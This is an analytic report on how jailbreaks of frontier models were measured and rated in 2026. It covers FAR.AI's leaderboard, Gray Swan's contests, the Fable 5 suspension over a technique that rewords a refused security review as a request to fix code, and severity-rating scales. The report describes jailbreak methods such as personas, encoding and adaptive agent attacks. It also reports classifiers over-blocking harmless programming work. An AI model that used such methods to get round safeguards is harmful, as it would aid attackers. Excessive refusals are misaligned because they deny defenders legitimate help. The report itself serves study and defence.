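Two organisations published results in 2026 that do name the models. FAR.AI's leaderboard, released in July, measures the cost of finding a universal jailbreak. Timm and colleagues collected 67 techniques, mostly from research papers, code repositories and online forums, and rewrote them because they assumed companies had already patched widely shared prompts.

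Twenty-three of the techniques can carry a forbidden request on their own, and the other 44 modify it or follow it up. Against the secret-word bot, an attacker might start with an unfinished page of a cookery book, with a gap where the answer belongs. The attacker could then add a persona, put the page into Morse code and ask for more detail once the bot replies. The techniques allow more than 100 million combinations. FAR.AI tested 1,000 that a program assembled at random and 500 that an experienced red teamer put together, discarding weak ones in early rounds to save money.

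The 360 goals include 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. A combination counted as universal if it succeeded on more than 75 per cent of the goals in at least one domain.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 chosen by an expert | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
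| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

The costs assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, and *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) cautions that they are not market prices. Jailbreaking Grok 4.5 in the cyber domain alone cost only $24. Grok 4.5 improved on its predecessor, Grok 4.3, only in biology, where the expert's combinations had included ten universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 did as badly as Grok 4.3 or worse.

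Compared with human labels for 600 responses, the judge in these tests counted 2.3 per cent of failed attempts as successes and missed 23.6 per cent of real successes. The counts of universal jailbreaks are therefore more likely to be too low than too high. The gap between the two pairs of models still holds, since even the 500 combinations an expert had picked as promising produced nothing on Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

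The zeros are less conclusive than they look, however. If a share p of all the possible combinations were universal jailbreaks, the chance of finding none among 1,000 random ones would be

$$(1-p)^{1000}$$

which is about 5 per cent when p is 0.3 per cent. A random search that finds nothing thus leaves open a share of up to roughly 0.3 per cent, and 0.3 per cent of 100 million is 300,000. The expert's failure makes so many working combinations less plausible, but it can't exclude a few.

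Timm and colleagues worry that an attacker whom one model refuses will try another. For tasks that all four models can do, the public would then be only as well protected as the weakest safeguards allow, and better defences on Fable 5 would achieve little. Those defences would matter more for tasks that only the strongest models can do, which is also where the institute's argument for delay is most convincing.

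### Gray Swan's tracker

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers many more models, and newer ones. By early December 2026 it had published results for 54 models on its tests of safeguards against chemical and biological misuse. It reports the chance that a single attempt succeeds. For GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, the figures were 1.4 per cent on chemistry and 2.9 per cent on biology. For Google's Gemini 4 Neon they were 5.7 and 6.2 per cent.

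The company keeps its test questions private so that developers can't train on them, and it collects attacks through public contests. Since September 2024 it has held 19 contests and paid more than $1 million in prizes. Some contests targeted agents instead of chatbots. According to Gray Swan's *Latest News*, 464 people made more than 272,000 prompt injection attempts on 13 models in one contest, and some attempts succeeded against every model.

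In the November 2026 contest, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages. They broke a model's safeguards 157,308 times, or in 2.8 per cent of attempts, but only 1,179 people, about a quarter, succeeded at all. The hardest model to break was GPT-6.1 Terra, at 0.3 per cent, and the easiest was Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, at 11.4 per cent. Gray Swan counts each message as an attempt, so someone who succeeds only on the 20th message has a success rate of 5 per cent. The rates are therefore lower than they would be if it counted conversations.

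FAR.AI and Gray Swan measure different things, so their figures can't be converted into each other. A model could have a success rate of 1.4 per cent per attempt because a few questions are easy to get answered, while no single technique works on most of them, in which case FAR.AI would report zero universal jailbreaks. Another model could have the same average because nearly every technique fails but one works every time, and it would be far more dangerous if used by someone who knew that technique. Low rates per attempt also add up over many attempts. iAfrica, summarising a TechCrunch report on the tracker, notes that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weakened under sustained pressure. It adds that open-weight models were generally easier to manipulate than closed ones, as the institute had found.

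### Why experts still get through

A model can resist every public technique because its developer has studied them. Companies train classifiers on known jailbreaks and look for prompts spreading online. The 67 techniques in FAR.AI's test are therefore the attacks a careful developer is most likely to have prepared for, so Timm and colleagues designed the test as a minimum.

Such a test leaves out two advantages that experts have. They can invent a technique that was in nobody's training data, as the institute's team did for the model that took more than seven hours. They can also use the target's responses to refine an approach that partly worked until it succeeds. FAR.AI excluded methods that search in this way because running them for every goal would have cost too much, although Timm and colleagues acknowledge that such methods can be particularly effective against the most robust models.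 Even the expert who assembled the 500 combinations had to fix them in advance and spread them evenly over the 23 main techniques. These combinations worked best where random ones already did, so the expert mostly found more efficient ways to exploit known weaknesses.

None of FAR.AI's 1,500 fixed combinations was a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the coding agents in the *RedDarwin* experiments, which could adjust their attacks after each reply, succeeded on all 50 of their goals against the same model. The comparison isn't exact, because the agents could use a different technique for every goal, and FAR.AI restricted its goals to weapons and cyberattacks, where companies concentrate their classifiers.

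## The Fable 5 suspension and the rating of severity, June to November 2026

In July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had just spent more than two weeks offline because of a narrow jailbreak. FAR.AI's leaderboard from that month lists no universal jailbreak for the model. American officials considered the narrow technique a danger to national security, while Anthropic considered it minor. A security expert who had read the evidence said it was not a jailbreak. The dispute led Anthropic, and later an industry body, to propose scales for rating how serious a jailbreak is.

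### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, which Anthropic considers better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to selected partners for defensive work. Fable 5 was for the general public and had classifiers to block requests for help with hacking.

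Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a way past some of those safeguards. Amazon promptly told Anthropic, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else, and they referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of every company's frontier models, not only Anthropic's. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026).

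It is unclear whether Amazon was testing the model on its own initiative. Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model* cites a Politico report that the government had asked Amazon for feedback. Amazon said only that governments often seek its advice on security risks and that it doesn't share the details.

On Friday 12 June, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat without giving details. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m., and both models were offline by about 10 p.m.

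The government sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which tells a single company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this use of export controls unprecedented. Anthropic needed a licence before it gave any foreign national access to either model, even one who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The letter did not order a shutdown, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone.

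### What the technique did

Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee, gave the most detailed outside account. Anthropic had given her Amazon's paper and asked for her opinion. She believed she was the only outside expert who had read it.

*The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* (Moussouris) reports that the researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security issues but complied when they asked it to fix the code instead. The researchers then turned the output into scripts for testing the patches, which took several manual steps. *‘Fix this code’* (Kahn, 2026) explains why this might help an attacker. A model has to find a flaw before it can fix it, so the patch reveals where the flaw is.

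On the night of the shutdown, Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had reviewed a demonstration of the technique, which found a few minor, previously known flaws. On 30 June it added that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, which makes the finding somewhat more serious than the first statement suggested.

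Anthropic's main argument was that other models could do the same. It reported that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open model Kimi K2.7 had found the same flaws. It also reported that every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, had reproduced the exploit demonstration. Anthropic's own account is the only source for these results. About 100 security professionals signed an open letter that made a similar point about GPT-5.5, Kimi and other Claude models, but Moussouris wrote that her colleagues hadn't yet read Amazon's paper. Their letter is therefore informed opinion about what such models can generally do, and doesn't confirm Anthropic's tests.

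### Was it a jailbreak?

Under Wei and colleagues' definition, this was probably a jailbreak, because Fable 5 refused a request and then gave much of the same information when the researchers reworded it. Under Chao and colleagues' formula, it depends on the goal G. The attack succeeded if G is to find flaws in a piece of code, but not if G is to obtain the advanced hacking that sets Mythos apart, because it produced only a few patches for simple flaws.

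Moussouris rejected the label, arguing that people who defend software need a model that can fix bugs, explain why the fixes matter and test them. She called this the most valuable thing a model can do for defence, and "not a guardrail bypass". By this reasoning, the model's mistake was its first refusal. She also argued that removing the behaviour would make the model worse at repairing software.

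Anthropic's position lay between these two. It sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones get through, and calls this extra blocking a safety margin. The developer of the guessing game might likewise protect the word "marmalade" by blocking every mention of oranges. A player could then get past the classifier by getting the bot to describe an orange grove, without learning the word.

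Anthropic calls a bypass of this kind a minor jailbreak and considers narrow harmful jailbreaks and universal ones more serious. It rated every Fable 5 jailbreak reported by 30 June as minor. It had given Fable 5 a larger safety margin than any earlier model. With a larger margin, the classifier blocks more harmless requests that users can then try to get past it, so a simple count of jailbreaks can rise even as the model becomes safer.

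### The government's case

David Sacks, a technology adviser to President Trump, set out the administration's case on 13 June, writing that a trusted partner of both sides had broken through the guardrails between the consumer model and Mythos's full hacking abilities (Tom's Hardware, *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*, 2026). The administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Amodei refused. Sacks said the administration had then imposed the controls "reluctantly".

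Sacks also accused Anthropic of inconsistency. In a post that New Kerala (2026) quotes, he wrote that the company had promoted Mythos as a "cyberweapon" that needed regulation, so it could hardly dismiss a jailbreak that let people operate one. This argument has some force, because Anthropic had justified selling Fable 5 by pointing to its safeguards, and a flaw in them two days after release was a reason for concern until someone had assessed its severity. But the conclusion holds only if the technique gave access to Mythos's special abilities, which Anthropic and Moussouris both denied. According to Anthropic, Lutnick's letter gave no details of the security concern that could have shown whether it did.

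Officials also gave reasons that had little to do with the technique. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) describes Lutnick's letter, in which he cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or elsewhere could deploy the models. Semafor reported that the White House also suspected that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that officials had not mentioned this when they discussed the jailbreak, and that it blocks access from inside China. An official told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. That would explain why Anthropic failed to persuade the government by comparing what the technique had produced with weaker models, since the official was concerned with what the model could do.

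The two sides also disagreed about what had happened before the release. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved it. According to The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible*, officials complained that the company hadn't waited for a new government clearinghouse. A presidential order of 2 June had called for a voluntary system of government review.

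In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, defended the decision before a House committee. He said it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. S&P Global (2026) reports that the bureau had not consulted other departments and that Kessler said it didn't have to. When a representative asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the Commerce Department. Anthropic, the only source for this claim, reports that CAISI's researchers later tested both the original and the revised safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

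Critics questioned the letter's legal basis and the motive behind it. Export-control specialists told Reuters that the regulations don't control remote use, which is how customers use such models. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the institute LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". Senator Mark Warner, quoted by CyberScoop, pointed to the administration's open hostility to Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. Sacks denied that the letter had any connection with that dispute.

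### How access returned

Talks in Washington had stalled by 16 June. On 26 June the government let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) quotes a letter in which Lutnick wrote that his department had evaluated the "diversion risks now presented" by the models. According to DW, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks proactively and to cooperate with the government.

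Anthropic had also trained a new classifier, which the company said blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time. It admitted that the classifier also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. In July Moussouris complained of "trigger-happy guardrails that shoot down defenders".

When the classifier blocks a request, the software passes it to Opus 4.8. Anthropic says Opus 4.8 can find the same flaws that Fable 5 found for Amazon. If so, the new classifier met the government's demand for a fix but did little to limit what an attacker could find.

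### Anthropic's severity scale

Anthropic argued that governments had no agreed standard for when to act on a jailbreak. In July Anthropic published an early draft of one, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, or CJS, and invited criticism. It has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. A reviewer scores the jailbreak on four axes:

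- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have. The top score of 4 requires expert-level output, or output that greatly speeds up experts' work, with severe consequences if someone misuses it. Unreliable output scores lower, because the attacker needs expertise to pick out the parts that work.
- Breadth is the number of different targets, tasks or types of attack on which the technique works. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores 0.
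- Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn a known technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique. A public technique gets full marks. One that takes months of specialist work, or that a trusted person keeps secret, can score 0.

If g, b, w and d are the four scores in that order, the initial level is

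$$\text{level} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } g = 0 \\ \mathrm{band}(g+b+w+d) & \text{if } g > 0 \end{cases}$$

where "band" converts the total into a level. Reviewers may raise this level but can't lower it. They might do so if the jailbreak revealed a critical new flaw in widely used software, if the developer had no quick fix, or if an attacker could combine the jailbreak with others.

The discretion to raise a level helps because adding scores can give the same total to techniques of very different severity. A technique that scores 4 for capability gain and 1 on each of the other three axes totals 7, as does one that scores 1 for capability gain and 2 on each of the others. The first might give an expert a devastating new weapon, while the second might be a fairly well-known trick that helps a little.

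### The Log4Shell example

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a very widely used logging component. The flaw became public in December 2021. Anthropic imagines someone jailbreaking a model and getting it to find Log4Shell, first in December 2021 and then today.

| | December 2021 | Today |
|---|---|---|
| What the jailbroken model finds | Log4Shell | Log4Shell |
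| Other tools that can find it | None, by assumption | Every vulnerability scanner |
| Capability gain | Above 0 | 0 |
| Result | Reviewer scores the other three axes | Scoring stops at CJS-0 |

The model's output is the same in both cases. In 2021 it would have given an attacker a way into many systems whose owners did not know of the danger, but today the attacker could run a free scanner instead. The technique might now be better known and easier to use, which would raise its scores on two other axes, but the reviewer stops before scoring them.

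Amazon's technique would be rated in much the same way. Asking a model to fix some code takes almost no skill, and the technique was widely known after June, so it would score highly for discoverability and, apart from the manual work afterwards, for ease of use. If other models could produce everything that Fable 5 did, its capability gain would be 0 and its level CJS-0. If Sacks was right that it gave access to Mythos's abilities, its capability gain could be as high as 4. The scale doesn't resolve that disagreement, but testers could measure the capability gain by giving the same code to other models.

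### The Frontier Model Forum's framework

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, released version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework, which covers jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. Kumari, in *Explained*, notes that the Forum is inviting comments until 21 December. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, in Tom's Hardware, reports that the Forum advises against relying on the framework before that date.

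A reviewer scores a jailbreak from 0 to 3 on four measures. Capability gain and capability scope make up its severity, and ease of deployment and ease of discovery make up its likelihood. The framework adds severity and likelihood to give a final rating from low to critical. This resembles ordinary risk assessment, which separately considers how bad an event would be and how likely it is.

| | Anthropic's draft | The Forum's framework |
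|---|---|---|
| What the attacker gets | Capability gain and breadth | Capability gain and scope |
| How soon harm could follow | Ease of weaponisation and discoverability | Ease of deployment and discovery |
| Highest capability gain | Expert-level output, or great acceleration of experts | Abilities similar to those of the model without safeguards |
| If there is no capability gain | Scoring stops at CJS-0 | The final rating can't rise far |

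Capability gain has more influence than the other scores because it sets both a floor and a ceiling for the overall rating. Suppose one jailbreak scores 0 for capability gain and 3 for everything else, and another scores 3 for capability gain and 0 for everything else. Simple addition would make the first seem far worse, with 9 points out of 12 against 3. Instead, the ceiling limits the rating of the first, and the floor keeps the rating of the second from falling too low. Tom's Hardware gives the example of a jailbreak that gets a model to flood a website with traffic, which adds little capability because criminals can already buy that service.

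When a jailbreak scores 0 for capability gain, the Forum still expects developers to deal with it under their usage policies and normal security procedures.

The top score for capability gain is harder to interpret because it is based on a comparison with the same model without safeguards, while the bottom score is based on a comparison with outside tools. A complete jailbreak of a weak model could qualify for both scores, because the model might do everything it is capable of and still offer nothing beyond what those tools provide. Anthropic's version avoids this problem by using human experts as the standard for the top score.

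### Rewarding spread instead

0DIN, Mozilla's bug-bounty programme for AI, had earlier published a different formula, which gives a jailbreak a higher score if it succeeds on more models and on models from more vendors.

The two approaches can rate the same technique in opposite ways. Suppose a rewording gets eight models from five companies to point out a simple flaw in some code. 0DIN's formula gives the technique a higher score because it works on many models. Under the scales from Anthropic and the Forum, jailbreaking any one of these models seems to add little, because the other seven will do the same task.

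Both results make sense because the scores serve different purposes, and neither can replace the other. A bounty programme is meant to find weaknesses that many companies have to fix, and a technique that works on all their models may reveal a flaw in how the whole industry trains them. A government considering a recall wants to know what would change if one model were withdrawn.

### Does a jailbreak matter only by what it adds?

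Judging jailbreaks by how much capability attackers gain makes the most sense when deciding whether to withdraw a product. Anthropic said that no company can currently make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, and that requiring recalls for narrow ones would halt nearly all new releases. A recall also takes useful tools away from defenders. If attackers can get the same help elsewhere, that loss harms the public and brings almost no protection.

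But "elsewhere" may mean other models with weak safeguards. Let cᵢ be the most harmful help that a jailbroken model i can give, and let b be the help available from all tools other than these models. If the baseline includes what the other models will do when jailbroken, the capability gain from model i is

$$g_i = c_i - \max\left(b,\; \max_{j \neq i} c_j\right)$$

Suppose jailbreaks of five companies' models each give an attacker help rated 7 on some scale, and the best other tool gives help rated 4. Each jailbreak then has a capability gain of 0, because the other four models give the same help. If all five companies fixed their models, the attacker would be left with help rated 4. Each company could therefore correctly call its own jailbreak insignificant, even though the five together made attackers considerably stronger. The problem is less serious when the baseline includes an open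 model such as Kimi K2.7, because no company can withdraw copies that people have already downloaded.

Some people may also lack the skills to use an existing tool, such as a scanner or a specialist forum, but be able to use a chatbot. Under Anthropic's draft, the score for capability gain depends on whether the output helps experts and "not only novices", so a jailbreak that made many novices slightly dangerous could get a low score. That is reasonable if the worst attacks come from experts, but less so if the main danger is a large increase in ordinary crime.

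A jailbreak that adds little capability can also expose a serious weakness in a safeguard. StrongREJECT, for example, contains only questions that a person with internet access could answer. A jailbreak that worked on every question would reveal a lot about a model's defences, but its output would add almost nothing to what is already online. The same technique might work on more dangerous requests or on later, more capable models. Reviewers would therefore have to rate the submitted example, test what else the technique can unlock, and rate it again when new models come out.

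Severity scales built around capability gain are also hard to apply to agents. Kumari reports Microsoft's view that the severity of an incident depends on its consequences, such as whether someone gained unauthorised access or triggered an automated action. If an attacker jailbreaks a company's assistant and gets it to send out customer records, the assistant may have written nothing that the attacker couldn't write unaided. The attacker benefits from the assistant's access to the records, which a more capable model elsewhere would not have. The scales would need to count access as a capability, or leave such cases to ordinary security ratings.

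Capability gain is therefore a sound basis for deciding how urgently to respond to a particular finding, but it is a poor measure of how well a safeguard works.

### Who chooses the baseline

Capability gain depends on which other tools count as available and how hard testers try to get the same result from them. Developers have an interest in both choices, because a jailbreak of their own model appears less serious when other tools can do more. Anthropic argued in June that Amazon's technique added nothing, and a month later it published a scale that would give such a technique the lowest possible rating. Anthropic's interest in the rating doesn't make the scale wrong, and it developed the scale with partners that included Amazon, but that interest is a good reason for someone else to measure what other tools can do.

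Barton-Cooper and Gleave criticize more broadly how developers grade jailbreaks of their own models. Companies like to announce that their models have withstood outside testing, so they have a reason to play down successful attacks. They often grade by rules that outsiders can't see, and a finding that one company considers critical may hardly interest another. Barton-Cooper and Gleave welcome Anthropic's scale as a start, but want public rules, appeals to an independent expert and published figures on how often a company overrules that expert.

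Gleave also has an interest here, because he runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers. A government is not automatically a neutral judge either, as the doubts about the Fable 5 decision showed. An independent body would be more credible if it published its comparisons so that other testers could repeat them.

### The dispute over disclosure

When security researchers find a flaw in ordinary software, they usually tell the vendor privately and publish after an agreed period. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that jailbreaks need a similar system. They found that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers to offer any concrete way to report jailbreaks. Both companies run bounty programmes for jailbreaks that elicit help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and these programmes require a non-disclosure agreement. The agreements can prevent a researcher from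 discussing a jailbreak even after the company has fixed it, and it is unclear whether they allow the researcher to warn another company whose model has the same weakness.

Reports sent through other channels can go unanswered. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed a universal jailbreak to xAI, with screenshots of detailed guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automatic reply. Google has said that bug-reporting programmes are unsuitable because fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work by several kinds of specialist. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. They suspect that fear of lawsuits also discourages companies from inviting reports, since a written record of a danger could later help someone prove negligence.

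The companies have a reason for secrecy, because criminals can also use a powerful technique if a researcher publishes it before the developer has fixed the weakness. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this and would keep prompts and harmful outputs confidential. They object to agreements that also keep the weakness's existence secret indefinitely.

After the suspension, Anthropic opened a programme with looser rules for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. It pays nothing but requires no non-disclosure agreement. Researchers may publish their findings once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and may also warn other companies. Because Anthropic kept its stricter rules for jailbreaks involving weapons of mass destruction, Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the looser ones to outside pressure.

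In the longer term, they propose an independent clearinghouse that would receive and rate reports, alert every affected company and the relevant authorities at the same time, and let researchers publish after a limited delay. The clearinghouse would be modelled on the CERT Coordination Center, which has done similar work for software since 1988. In July 2026, researchers at several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems to that centre.

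A clearinghouse might have helped with Fable 5, because the parties lacked a severity rating they all trusted and enough time to produce one. According to Herrera and Nolan, Anthropic already knew about Amazon's technique when the government heard of it, so passing on the news would not have helped.

Some jailbreakers stay outside these programmes. In July 2026 Pliny the Liberator, a pseudonymous jailbreaker with a large following, claimed to have found a universal technique but withheld it. This kept criminals from using the technique, but it also meant that nobody else could check the claim. On Anthropic's scale, a technique that a trusted person keeps secret can score 0 for discoverability, but a reviewer can't score the other three axes without seeing what the technique does. Secrecy protects the public only until somebody else finds the same method, and the developer can't fix the weakness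 before then unless the discoverer shares the method privately.
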